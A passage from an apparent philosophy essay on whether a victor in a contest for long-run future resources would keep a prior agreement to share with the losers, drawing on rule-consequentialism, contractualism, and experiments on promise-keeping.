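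To get a rule about divisions, one has to hold the parties' aims fixed and ask which rule would be best, by each party's standards, if rivals generally accepted it. This changes Hooker's theory. He does not count the burden of getting people to abandon views they already hold, because a sexist society's attachment to its rules should not count against a better code. A winner could likewise argue that the losers' attachment to aims it considers mistaken should not count. But the parties made the agreement because neither could talk the other out of its aims, and a code that ignored this would not help them decide what to sign.

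### Four rules for winners

With aims held fixed, we can compare the rules that winners might follow. The figures below use the two-power example, in which the gamble without a division is worth 2 to each side.

| Rule that the parties generally accept | What a final winner does | Worth to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep a division | Hands over 5,000 units | 3.70 |
| Keep it unless you have won for good | Keeps everything | 2 |
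| Keep it unless, by your own values, the losers would use their share badly | Keeps everything if its values condemn the losers' plans | 2.85 if half of winners would find this, 2 if all would |
| Keep it unless the losers would do something that both sides condemned when they signed | Usually hands over 5,000 units | 3.53 if the exception applies one time in ten |

If people generally accepted the rule that lets final winners renege, agreements to divide the long-run future would disappear. Parties could still make agreements about contests that nobody wins permanently, but the threat of retaliation would enforce most of those anyway.

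An exception for bad uses sounds more reasonable, but each winner would have to judge whether it applied, and a winner with a totalizing view would almost always find that it did.

Judged before the outcome is known, the exception would prevent very little harm, though a party that hates its rival's aims might still want it because it expects the exception to prevent a great deal. An even split gives the rival 5,000 units for certain. Without a split, the rival has a 50% chance of 10,000, which is also 5,000 on average. If harm is proportional to resources, the expected harm is the same either way, and the division is still better by 1.70.

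The harm could also follow the logarithmic scale, so that a rival does nearly as much damage with half the resources as with all of them. If each side minds its rival's resources *k* times as much as it values its own, the division is better than the gamble by 1.70 × (1 − *k*). Both sides should therefore sign if *k* is below 1, even though they know the rival's share will do some harm, and neither should sign if *k* is above 1. Either way, a winner learns nothing new when it finds that it dislikes what the losers are doing.

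The exception is therefore useful mainly for plans that the parties could not have foreseen or that both condemn. Rivals can write an exception for such plans into the agreement while either side might still need the protection.

Linear values make the comparison much closer. Two linear parties that want the same resources gain nothing from an even split, so a rule that requires sharing is worth the same to them as one that allows reneging, unless the division would also have prevented a costly struggle. If the struggle would have destroyed a fifth of the resources, for example, the sharing rule is worth 5,000 units to each side, compared with 4,000 for the rule that allows reneging.

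Hooker breaks ties in favour of the code closest to conventional morality, because large changes to people's rules tend to have unexpected and usually bad effects. Conventional morality includes keeping promises, so his version could require a linear winner to share even though nobody gained from the deal. But a winner has little reason to accept the tie-breaker, since it would gain 5,000 units by ignoring it and may not much care how far a code departs from custom.

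### Before the victory or from now on

All the figures in the table are for parties that do not yet know who will win. After a final victory, general acceptance of a rule against reneging will not lead to any further deals and will only leave the winner 0.30 worse off. So the winner can accept Hooker's test and still claim that the best code for the future allows it to renege.

His formulation does not clearly rule this out. The code must be the best one for each new generation to accept, and the generations born after the victory will have no rivals to divide anything with. But they will still make promises to one another, so they will need a general rule about keeping them. An exception for promises to defeated rivals would take a little extra teaching, and it might make the winner's people wonder what other exceptions their leaders might make. These drawbacks seem small compared with half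 of all future resources.

In a 2005 version of his theory, quoted by Woollard (2022) in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, Hooker leaves out generations that come after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to accept. He presumably did not want future people with better minds to set an impossible standard for the rest of us. Advanced AI might be such a development, since designers could perhaps give an AI system a demanding code with almost no difficulty. On this wording, an AI winner would be judged by the code that was best for the generations before it, and those generations still had divisions to make. But this argument depends on a clause written for another purpose, which Hooker could easily reword.

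The distinction between actual and expected value matters here too. If the right rules are those that actually turn out best, the winner can point out that a rule requiring it to share turned out worse by its own values. Hooker prefers expected value, partly because people cannot be blamed for following rules whose bad effects they could not foresee. He bases the probabilities on the evidence available at the time. The evidence at signing favoured a rule of always sharing, by 3.70 to 2, but the evidence at payment includes the victory.

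The losers have a good argument for judging the rule from the time of signing. The division was a single arrangement that ran from signature to payment, and its benefits came from the parties' accepting a rule that covered all of it. A winner that starts counting on the day of its victory leaves out the benefits the rule was meant to produce. But this only shows that the earlier date gives a fairer picture of the rule. A winner that cares only about what it can still affect will reply that it cannot affect the past.

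### When the losers' share looks wasted

Moral codes also need room for emergencies. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, includes an overriding rule to prevent disaster, even by lying, stealing or breaking a promise. A winner might think that leaving half of the future to people who will waste it is the worst disaster imaginable.

How bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster depends on the rule one would have to break. Hooker thinks it takes a much smaller disaster to justify breaking a promise than to justify seriously injuring somebody. Woollard agrees, since otherwise the theory would either forbid saving a life by breaking a promise or allow cutting off one person's legs to save another person's life. This helps the winner's case, since it would only be breaking a promise.

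*Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* objects that Hooker does not explain precisely how the disaster exception fits his framework. If a disaster is anything the agent considers bad enough, the exception conflicts with the rest of the theory, and nearly every linear winner could use it. The conflict disappears if the code determines what counts as a disaster. Leonard Kahn, whom Woollard discusses, proposes that a situation is a disaster when allowing everyone to break the rule to prevent it would have better results than forbidding them to. Woollard accepts the general approach but would also count the cost of getting people to accept such a rule.

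By this standard, a share that merely looks wasted is not a disaster, however large it is. If winners could renege whenever they thought the losers would waste their share, rivals with totalizing views could no longer agree on any division. But letting winners refuse to provide resources for torture would prevent only deals in which somebody wanted to torture, and most parties would gladly do without those.

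Kahn imagines a demon who will torture 8,000,000 Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. If the demon threatens one fewer person each time, does the number ever become too small to justify the lie? Woollard thinks a single victim would be enough to justify an ordinary lie. For a worse act, such as cutting off Harriet's finger, she doubts that the best code would contain an exact number. People could hardly learn a separate number for every rule and situation, and they would not believe that one victim more or less made a great moral difference.

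Richard Arneson asks why, if it is wrong to follow rules into a disaster, it isn't also wrong to follow them into a near-disaster. A winner could use this argument to justify breaking the agreement, by describing the losers' plans as close enough to torture. In everyday life, friends and courts can challenge someone who stretches a vague exception, but nobody can challenge a final winner. The parties should therefore write long lists of exceptions and exact thresholds into the agreement, which they can do because, unlike a moral code, it doesn't have to be learned by everyone.

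### Whether the exceptions swallow the rule

Once the code allows an exception for disasters, critics ask why it should not allow others. If stealing would do more good in some situation, a rule against stealing except in that situation seems better than a plain rule against stealing. Critics could repeat this argument for every such case. The best rules would then require exactly what act consequentialism requires, and rule consequentialism would be a more complicated way of reaching the same conclusions.

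Hooker replies that he ranks codes by the results of teaching and accepting them, not just by the results of perfect obedience. A long list of exceptions would be hard to learn, people would misuse it to suit themselves, and others would trust them less. This reply is convincing for human beings, but less so for an AI system that could learn any number of exceptions and apply them without bias.

The case for keeping divisions does not depend on this reply. An exception for final winners would ruin them even if every party understood it perfectly and never misused it. A winner that reneged would be applying the rule correctly, so the other side would never sign. Even with no allowance for temptation or teaching, the amended rule is worth 2 and the plain rule 3.70.

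A narrower exception would do less damage. Suppose the rule told everyone to keep their divisions except one named country, which could break its division in one particular contest. Countries would still agree to other divisions, and the rival would still sign this one if it didn't know about the exception. Hooker's theory rules out a secret exception because he thinks moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know. If the rival knew, it would refuse to sign. A winner that makes an exception for itself after its victory is relying on a rule it could not have announced beforehand.

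Liberman has the opposite worry, that Hooker's argument about trust supports rules that are too strict. Hooker allows people to break a promise that rested on false information or conflicts with a more important duty. But people who are eager to escape their promises will also be too quick to decide that they were misinformed or have a more important duty. If the danger of self-deception rules out one excuse, it seems to rule out these as well.

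She suggests on his behalf that third parties could judge whether an excuse was good and blame those who misused it. This would work for ordinary promises but not for a final winner, which could ignore the blame. The best rule for divisions may therefore allow fewer excuses than the best rule for other promises. For example, a winner that claims the losers signed in bad faith should perhaps have to convince a judge whom both sides chose before the contest ended.

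### Worshipping the rule

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought it was superstitious "rule worship" to follow a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good, because the only point of the rule was to do good. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* describes a similar complaint, that if rules are correct because of the good they do, it seems "rather arbitrary" to refuse to judge acts the same way.

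Smart's charge is most persuasive when a rule reaches a case it was not designed for, like a speed limit on an empty road at night. But a division is designed for the case where one side has won and must hand over shares. The losers would not have signed without that requirement, and the winner would then have had no protection against losing. Smart could still answer that the protection is now in the past and that handing over the shares will not improve it.

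Hooker answers the charge of incoherence by arguing that a rule consequentialist need not be committed to maximising the good. He starts from moral beliefs that people already have, such as that it is wrong to break promises, attack the innocent or neglect one's children, and argues that rule consequentialism accounts for these beliefs better than its rivals do. Someone who accepts the theory for this reason does not contradict herself when she keeps a promise even though breaking it would do more good, because she was never trying to produce as much good as possible.

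### Why a value system would adopt the theory

A winning value system can use Hooker's answer if its members already believe that promises bind them. The answer gives them a principle that explains this belief and helps them decide which excuses to allow. But it doesn't help a value system whose members care only about outcomes, because they have no prior beliefs about promises for the theory to fit.

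A value system could also reach rule-consequentialism by the route that *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes. Someone who thinks that the main goal of morality is to produce good consequences might conclude that the best moral theory is the one whose acceptance would produce them. This reasoning looks attractive before the contest, because both sides would gain if rivals generally accepted a theory that required winners to share.

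But no single party can choose whether a rule is generally accepted. Hooker notes that act consequentialism recommends to each person the way of deciding that would be best for that person to adopt, while rule consequentialism recommends the one that would be best for everyone to adopt. These recommendations differ in the two-power case. Suppose that nine in ten rivals accept the rule and nobody can tell which ones do. A party that accepts it can expect about 3.51, while one that only pretends to accept it can expect about 3.66, because it gets 4 instead of 3.70 when it wins. Both do far better than they would with no deal.

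If rivals can detect pretenders, a value system may benefit from sincerely accepting the rules. Even then, a value system that cares only about outcomes does not need to believe that rule consequentialism is true. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, points out that people who judge every choice by the good it promotes can still decide in another way when that promotes more good. They can follow a rule for as long as doing so helps, and it no longer helps a final winner.

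A contractualist argument for the theory comes closer to the winner's situation. John Harsanyi proposed that the right rules are those people would choose if they knew nothing specific about themselves. Richard Brandt instead imagined people with full information, ordinary concerns and roughly equal bargaining power. The parties to a division did not have to imagine much of this. They knew their own values but not who would win, and when the odds were even they had roughly equal power. In those conditions, both would have chosen the rule that winners must share.

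The argument gives the winner a reason to honor the agreed division only if the winner cares about being able to justify its conduct to others, or about what it would have chosen before it knew the result. Many people do care about these things. A system concerned only with how much of some good exists does not, so it can agree that everyone would have chosen the rule and still keep the losers' share.

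Rivals should therefore find out why a party accepts rule consequentialism before they rely on it. A party that accepts it because of its good results may abandon it once those results have all occurred. A party that already believed promises bind, and accepted the theory because it made sense of that belief, would have no reason to give it up after winning.

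## How much a winner can be asked to give up

In the opening example, the winner loses only 0.30 out of 4 by handing over half of its resources. A fairly small risk of revolt or a moderate dislike of breaking promises could outweigh a loss of that size, but neither would come close to outweighing a much larger one. The size of the loss depends on the winner's values and on the terms of the division, and the parties can choose the terms.

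### The opening example with linear values

Suppose both powers have linear values. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is then worth 5,000.5 to each side, and a guaranteed half is worth 5,000. The division gives them no useful insurance and lowers each side's expected value by half a unit. If they sign the agreement anyway, the winner can double what it has by reneging.

At even odds, the more a party gains by signing, the less it can gain by reneging after a win. Let total victory be worth 1 to the party and defeat 0, so that an even gamble between them is worth 0.5. If the agreed outcome is worth *v*, signing gains the party *v* − 0.5, and reneging after a win gains it 1 − *v*. These two gains add up to 0.5 whatever *v* is.

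| How value grows with resources | Worth of an even split | Gain from signing | Gain from reneging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Square root | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Linear | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

On the square-root scale, four times the resources are worth twice as much. By these figures, a party can have good reason to sign and still be strongly tempted to break the agreement if it wins.

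A party's values may also change between signing and winning. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that enormous wealth may lead people to concentrate on whichever of their preferences has the most slowly diminishing returns, and that reflection with superintelligent advisers may make linear views more common. Suppose a government signs because it wants security and comfort for its citizens. After winning, it can provide both with a small part of the 10,000 units, and its remaining goals may benefit from every further unit. Its gain from reneging could then rise from 0.08 towards 0.50.

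### What a linear party can get from a deal

A linear party can profit by selling insurance to a party that needs it. In an example from Moorhouse's paper for Forethought, Annie has linear values and Bob has logarithmic ones, and each will receive 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce. Bob promises Annie 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she promises him 8 if they are scarce. This raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. For Bob, it is as good as going from a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5.

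A linear side and a logarithmic side could make a similar bargain. Suppose the linear side promises to give up 100 of the 10,000 units if it wins, and the logarithmic side promises to give up 3,000 if it wins. The linear side can then expect 6,450 units instead of 5,000, and the logarithmic side's expected value rises from 2 to about 2.92. A linear winner would gain only 1% of the total by breaking the deal. A logarithmic winner would gain about 0.15, half of what it would gain by breaking an even split.

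Linear parties can also gain when they want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a large group with ordinary ideas of a good future and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, each gets a future close to the best it can imagine. Either side could easily keep this bargain after winning, because the utilitarians would give up only one galaxy among billions and the other group would give up galaxies it had little use for.

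Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each side considers such a world 90% as good as one designed entirely to its own taste. The agreement is then worth 0.9 to each, so signing gains 0.4 and reneging gains only 0.1, even though both sides have linear values.

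MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many linear views fit together so well, because each view's most efficient use of resources is likely to be very specific. People with similar views may even have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. For example, two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods can offer each other less than either can offer an environmentalist.

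Avoiding a war gives linear parties a reason to sign the agreement but doesn't make it any easier to keep. By the time the winner has to hand over what it promised, the war has already been avoided, and the winner still gains 5,000 units by reneging. Linear rivals that sign only from fear of war should therefore expect each other to renege, unless they also have one of the reasons discussed earlier, such as a belief that promises are binding.

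### Asking for less than half

Rivals who doubt that a winner would hand over half can ask for less. The table shows divisions in which the winner gives the loser a fixed share of the 10,000 units, whichever side wins. Each side's values are logarithmic in the units it receives, and each has an even chance of winning.

| Loser's share | Worth to each side beforehand | Part of the even split's benefit | Winner's gain from reneging |
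|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.50 | 29% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 3.00 | 59% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 87% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 3.70 | 100% | 0.30 |

A loser with 100 units is far better off than a loser with 1, and the next 4,900 units add less than the first 100 did. So a 1% share provides more than half the insurance of an even split, while the winner's temptation to renege is only about a seventieth as large. Reneging on a 1% share would not be worthwhile if it brought even a 0.11% chance of losing everything, compared with about 7.5% for an even split.

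Smaller shares also reduce the need for trust. An honest party that agrees to an even split with a party that reneges ends up 0.15 worse off than if it had taken the gamble. With a 1% share, it loses only about 0.002.

If the parties expect a winner to keep an even split with probability *q*, the deal is worth about 2 + 1.7*q*, as calculated earlier. A 1% share that winners would certainly hand over is worth more than this deal unless *q* is above about 59%, and a 10% share that they would certainly hand over is worth more unless *q* is above about 87%.

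Moorhouse suggests a similar cap to limit the damage from ill-considered deals, under which nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of an eventual claim. One of his examples shows how much someone might have to give up without a cap. Ava and Ben will each hold 50 units. There is a 10% chance that inquiry will vindicate a moral theory on which resources matter a hundred times as much as usual to Ava, but no more than usual to Ben. Ben agrees to give her all 50 of his units in that case, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers otherwise. This raises his expected holding from 50 to 50.4 units. If the theory is vindicated, he has to hand over everything he has for a deal with an expected gain to him of 0.4 units.

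A small share is harder to give up if the winner thinks the losers will do harm with it. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that many views give bad things more weight than good things, and that some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. If, by the winner's values, each unit of resources did ten times as much harm in the losers' hands as it could do good in the winner's, a linear winner that gave up a 1% share would lose 11% of what it could achieve.

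### Whether the stakes can be too high for a promise

People who believe that promises bind regardless of their results may still believe this only up to a point. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that such an act becomes permissible when refraining from it would have bad enough results. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

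If promises stop binding once a fixed amount of good is at stake, a promise to share most of the future would hardly ever bind. Suppose that one may break a promise in order to save a million lives. A utilitarian winner could create far more than a million happy lives with even 1% of several galaxies, so it might consider itself free to keep the losers' share. Its rivals would know this beforehand and would rely on its word only in agreements about smaller prizes.

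However, most people who believe in thresholds have in mind something like mass death or torture. A winner with 5,000 units can honour the division and still keep all its people alive, safe and prosperous. It can claim a catastrophe only by counting people who will never exist as though they had died. Total utilitarians often count this way, but many others don't think failing to create someone is a comparable wrong. If the losers' aims require resources on the same scale, they could use the same reasoning to call the winner's breach a catastrophe. A threshold that both sides could accept would have to depend on harms that both recognise, and moving resources from one side's projects to the other's is not one of them.

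The threshold might also rise with the seriousness of the wrong, as Hooker's standard for a disaster does, and withholding half of the future would then need a very strong justification. On the logarithmic scale, the winner gains 0.30 and the loser loses 3.70, while on a linear scale both figures are about 5,000. Ross thought that a promise should outweigh a small advantage in the total good, and here breaking the agreement brings no advantage. If both sides' aims count equally, a larger prize increases the gain and the loss together, so its size matters only to a winner that counts what it could do with the resources and gives the losers' plans no value.

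Critics such as Larry Alexander have objected that any exact threshold is arbitrary. This is awkward for a division, because two powers could replace one promise of 5,000 units with a thousand promises of 5. The winner might have to keep all of them if the threshold applied to each promise separately, and none if it applied to the total. It seems odd that what the winner owes should depend on how the lawyers drafted the deal. A party that accepts a threshold could avoid the difficulty by telling its rivals in advance the largest share it would feel bound to hand over, and they could then agree on a share below that limit.

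### Strains of commitment

The parties also need to consider whether they could bring themselves to keep the agreement. Rawls argued that people choosing the basic principles of their society should not agree to terms they might later be unable to honour. He called the difficulty of honouring such terms the "strains of commitment".

Gibbard (2006), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, explains the idea with a case adapted from Diane Jeske and Richard Fumerton. Two fathers know that one of them will be standing on a riverbank when two canoes capsize, but not which one. The father on the bank will have one of his children in the farther canoe, and the other father will have both of his in the nearer one. The father on the bank will have time to save either his own child or the other two. If the fathers agree that each should save his own child first, each has an even chance of losing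 two children or none. If they agree to save as many children as possible, each has an even chance of losing one or none, so they both prefer the second agreement.

One father then finds himself on the bank. He can tell himself that the other man would have done the same for him, which Gibbard calls a motive of fair reciprocity. But this motive may be too weak to make him let his own child drown, and it disappears if he thinks the other man would have broken the agreement. Gibbard concludes that if people cannot develop motives strong enough to keep such an agreement, they would not have made it. That gives the father some excuse for saving his own child.

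The excuse does not suit a winner with logarithmic values, which ends up with fifty times the 100 units it would once have accepted in place of the gamble. It fits a linear utilitarian better, since such a winner may see every unit it hands over as the loss of many happy lives and may feel much as the father does. But its rivals would have known its values before they signed, just as the two fathers know they love their children. If a party could foresee that it would be unable to part with half, it should have said so and offered a smaller share, rather than accept the protection of an even split and plead the strain later.

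Rawls was mainly concerned about people at the bottom, who he thought would find it very hard to accept worse prospects throughout their lives merely because others gained more. Neither side has to accept this in an even split, but without a division the loser is left with 1 unit. By his standard, letting the winner take everything would therefore strain the parties more than sharing. But a defeated party cannot withdraw from the arrangement, however much it resents it, so only the winner has to be able to bear the terms for the division to last.

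### Agreements that last as long as the balance of power

Rawls later distinguished two ways in which people with conflicting views can live under the same terms, which Ord (2015) summarises in *Moral Trade*. People in a modus vivendi cooperate because it serves their separate purposes, while those in an overlapping consensus cooperate "for the right reasons", which each side finds within its own view.

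Rawls illustrated a modus vivendi with Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They accepted toleration because neither could defeat the other, and either would have abandoned it after gaining the upper hand. An overlapping consensus survives changes in power because its supporters would keep supporting it even if their own view became dominant. A division between rivals is a modus vivendi if each side signs only because it might lose, and a final victory is the most extreme change in power possible.

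Some deals between people with different values need nothing more than a modus vivendi. In one of Ord's examples, Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the deal at any time, but neither wants to, because each still gets something valuable from the other. But a division is carried out only once, and the winner has already had its benefit by the time it has to give anything up.

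Different value systems could have their own reasons to support a division. A religious tradition might regard an oath as sacred, liberals might think that people with other aims should have room to pursue them, and utilitarians might doubt their theory enough to want others to try something else. None of these reasons depends on who has power. A totalizing view is the least likely to provide such a reason, since it leaves no protected place for rival aims.

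Rawls thought a modus vivendi could develop into something better. Most people's religious or philosophical views leave many political questions open, and people who live under fair terms for a long time may come to value those terms. Rivals who expected the contest to last for several generations could hope for this. It is much less likely if one side wins within a few years of signing the agreement, or if the winner is an AI system whose aims leave no questions open.

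The economist Ken Binmore raises a related problem for agreements made behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, where people choose terms without knowing which position they will occupy. Once the veil lifts, someone whose position turns out badly will want to choose again. Without an outside enforcer, Binmore argues, only terms that no one would want to renegotiate can last. In his theory, fairness helps people choose among arrangements that each of them already has reason to maintain, but it does not make them maintain any others.

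Binmore's argument favours an even split in one respect, because both sides receive 5,000 units whoever wins. But a winner can keep everything without going back behind the veil to reopen the terms. As Moorhouse notes, agreements made after people have learned their positions depend more on what each side could do without an agreement, and losers could do nothing. If Binmore is right, the parties can count only on terms that take nothing the winner values, such as leaving the losers places that it would never have used. His argument concerns what will last among people who act on their existing motives, however, and a winner could still have a good reason to keep terms that Binmore would expect it to break.

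### Agreements that nobody made

The parties to a division signed it, but some arguments for sharing would apply equally to a winner that had signed nothing, on the ground that it would have agreed if asked in time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this reasoning in his discussion of Rawls, concluding that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday a man doesn't know what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

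If the man had actually sold the painting on Monday, he would be in the same position as the woman who sold the uncut diamond, and could not get it back merely because he had learned its value. So on Dworkin's view, a winner that signed an agreement owes the losers their share, but if nobody approached it beforehand, it was lucky, and the losers cannot claim a share by describing the deal it would have made.

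Gibbard thinks that hypothetical agreement has more force than this. He thinks that when someone objects to an established practice, we can show that her objection is unreasonable by answering that this is how people do things, and that she would have agreed to it, for her own advantage, before she knew how it would affect her. This answer applies only where a practice already exists, so his disagreement with Dworkin is narrower than it looks. If states had long shared the gains from their victories, a new winner could not fairly object to doing the same, but a first winner, with no such practice before it, could.

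Gibbard also points out that it can be hard to say what people would have agreed to. In his example, one social arrangement is worth 9 to Ida and 1 to Jay, and another is worth 5 to Ida and 3 to Jay. Going by these numbers, someone equally likely to be either of them would choose the first, which averages 5, over the second, which averages 4. But 4 of Ida's 9 units come from a big funeral, which Jay would not value even if he were going to be Ida. By his standards, the first arrangement averages only 3, so he would choose the second. Each can therefore object to the arrangement the other would have chosen, and nobody can truthfully answer that they would have agreed to it.

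Rival value systems disagree about much more than funerals, but they do not need to imagine being each other to agree on a division. Each knows its own values and is uncertain only about whether it will win. Under that uncertainty, a winner with logarithmic utility would have agreed to an even split, so Gibbard's answer applies to that winner. Two rivals with linear utility who wanted the same resources would have had no reason to agree to one, unless they feared a destructive war. The argument from hypothetical agreement is therefore weakest against the winners who would gain most from keeping everything.

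The result would be different if the veil also hid the probabilities. Gibbard follows Harsanyi, whose parties have an equal chance of being anyone and so choose whatever gives the highest average. Lenman, in *Reconciling Our Aims*, a review of Gibbard's published lectures, considers a choice between one outcome where you have a great deal of fun and someone else has none, and another where you both have a considerable amount. Harsanyi's parties would choose the first if it contained more fun in total, and Lenman takes this as a sign that their veil is a poor model of fair agreement. Rawls's parties do not know the probabilities, and they protect whoever ends up worst off. They would choose an equal split even if their values were linear, since 5,000 units is far better than 1.

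This does not give every linear winner a reason to share. Lenman explains that Rawls meant his veil of ignorance to represent the idea of justice that best fits people's moral judgements on reflection, and did not offer it as a proof that it would be irrational to reject.

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has used hypothetical agreements to think about how to choose among "worldviews", its term for highly debatable sets of beliefs that favour different kinds of giving, such as reducing the suffering of farm animals or the risk of global catastrophe. It imagined people with different values negotiating before they knew how much money each would have. They might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the others would support each person's most important causes, up to the point where further spending achieved much less.

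The funder guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. If so, a party that divided its money equally among ten causes, including its own, would still accomplish half as much for its own cause as if it had spent everything there. If each of the ten had been equally likely to receive all the money, agreeing beforehand to divide it would have raised each one's expected result from a tenth of the best outcome to a half. But the winner would double what it achieved for its own cause by keeping everything, so even an agreement that greatly improves everyone's prospects beforehand can demand a large sacrifice.

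In January 2018 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation, developed the idea into what he called "fairness agreements". He treated worldviews as if they were separate agents and asked what deal they might have struck before anyone knew much about the world. Worldviews concerned with the long-term future and those concerned with the present might have agreed that the first would receive more money if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within a century turned out to be above one level, and the second would receive more if it was below another. The funder could then "enforce" the deal by adjusting its budget. Karnofsky expected that long-term causes would probably receive more than half of the money, partly because opportunities to reduce such risks seemed better than one would have guessed.

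Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the organisation, discussed the same budgeting problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She contrasted total utilitarianism with person-affecting views, which give little or no weight to creating new people. A total utilitarian can find a use for any amount of money, while someone concerned mainly with people alive today may need much less to achieve most of what they want.

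The funder is in some ways like a winner that never agreed to share, since it controls all of the money and faces no penalty for ignoring a fairness agreement. But it finds several of the worldviews plausible, so money spent on one it does not favour may still turn out to have been well spent by its own standards. This gives it a reason to share that a winner certain of its values lacks. Karnofsky also described his team as quite unsettled about how to work out which deals the worldviews would have made, and he left the final decisions to the people whose money it was.

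## What evidence there is on who keeps such bargains

Binmore claims that winners keep only the terms they would not want to reopen, and experimenters have tested small versions of this claim. In the closest test, villagers in Zimbabwe agreed to share their winnings before they knew how much each of them would win.

### Villagers who pooled their luck

*Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr 2003) reports an experiment with 678 people in 23 villages. Each person chose one of six gambles, each with an even chance of paying a high or a low amount. People played on two consecutive days. In 20 of the villages, they could form groups beforehand to share all their second-day winnings equally.

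In eight of these villages, nobody could leave a group. In six others, members could leave in secret once they knew the result of their own gamble. In the last six, they could leave only by raising a hand in front of the whole meeting.

| Rule for leaving | People who joined a group | Lucky members who left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 69% | None could |
| In secret | 41% | 7 of 32 |
| By raising a hand at the meeting | About a third | 1 of 34 |

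None of the unlucky members left. Of the 32 lucky members who could leave in secret, 25 stayed and shared. If winners in the two-power example were as reliable, the deal would be worth about 3.33 to each side beforehand, compared with 3.70 if every winner kept it and 2 without a deal. But 32 people is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be as low as 60% or as high as 90%. The villagers also chose their own groups and may have left out neighbours they expected to cheat, so people picked at random might be less reliable.

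Having to leave in public stopped nearly everyone from leaving, but it also seems to have discouraged people from joining, and no group in those villages had more than five members. Barr suggests that some people play alone because they know they would be tempted to leave and ashamed afterwards, while others may dislike quarrels so much that they would rather not find out who has cheated them. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, the published version of the study, similarly suggests that punishing a cheat is costly or that people's preferences change over time. Close monitoring might therefore make rivals more likely to keep a division but less willing to agree to one.

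The villagers also had to go on living together. In four of the five villages where Barr could check, the groups in the game resembled the networks through which people helped each other in ordinary life. Someone who left a group, even in secret, let down people whose help they might need after a bad harvest. In another experiment, pairs of students had good and bad luck over many rounds and could give each other money. Their gifts doubled when they were more likely to meet the same partner again. A final winner will never need the losers' help, so it has less reason to share than the villagers had.

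### What a promise adds

To see what people do when they expect no future dealings, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) paired anonymous strangers for a single game. The first player decided whether to trust the second. If she didn't, each got $5. If she did, the second player could take $14 and leave her nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave her $12 unless it landed on one. If she got nothing, she could not tell whether he had taken the $14 or rolled a one, so he had no reputation to protect. Among second players, 44% chose to roll when they could not send messages, and 67% did when they could write to their partners beforehand. Many of the messages were promises.

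Miettinen's *Promises and Conventions* describes Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation of why people keep promises. In their account, a promise makes the promisor think the other person is counting on him, and he would feel guilty about letting her down. If this were the whole explanation, a winner's guilt would fade as the losers gave up hope of getting their share.

Christoph Vanberg (2008) tested whether a person's own word matters as well. Pairs of strangers exchanged messages before a random draw decided which of them would choose whether to roll, so both made their promises without knowing their role, as the parties to a division do. Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner, who didn't know about the swap. Among choosers who had made a promise, about 73% rolled for the person they had made it to, but only about 54% rolled for a new partner who held someone else's promise,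 although they thought this partner expected them to roll just as much.

The 73% is close to the figure for villagers who could leave in secret. The 54% suggests that winners may be less likely to keep an agreement they inherited. A government that takes power after its predecessor signed the division is in the same position as the choosers with new partners, because the losers are relying on a promise it did not make.

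Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi (2015), in *The social contract in the laboratory*, studied groups that made a non-binding agreement, behind a veil of ignorance, on a rule for dividing money. People were likely to follow the rule, even at a cost to themselves, if they had taken part in the same agreement as the people they were dividing the money with. *Conformity preferences and the Rawlsian sense of justice* reports that the people who followed the rule were the ones who expected others to follow it. This could mean that expecting others to comply leads people to comply, but honest people may just assume that others are like them.

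In Miettinen's model, guilt grows with the harm that a breach does and disappears if the other side breaks the agreement too. He cites psychologists who hold that people can feel guilty even when their victim cannot retaliate, so guilt could protect losers who have no way to punish a breach. The psychologists also found that people feel guiltier about wronging someone they respect than someone they don't. A winner that despises the losers' aims may therefore feel little guilt, however much it has taken from them. It may also persuade itself that they would have broken the agreement, though in Miettinen's model only an actual breach by them would remove its guilt.

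### Larger temptations

Uri Gneezy (2005) measured how lying changes with the amounts at stake. One player knew which of two payments was better for the other and could lie about it to gain at the other's expense.

| Gain to the liar | Loss to the other player | Players who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

People lied less when the lie would do more harm, and more when they had more to gain. A winner with logarithmic values is most like the players in the second row, because it gains 0.30 by reneging and the loser loses 3.70. A linear winner is like those in the third row, because it gains as much as the loser loses. The results agree with the earlier calculations about which winners are more tempted, but they are a poor guide to how often winners would renege when the prize is half of all future resources.

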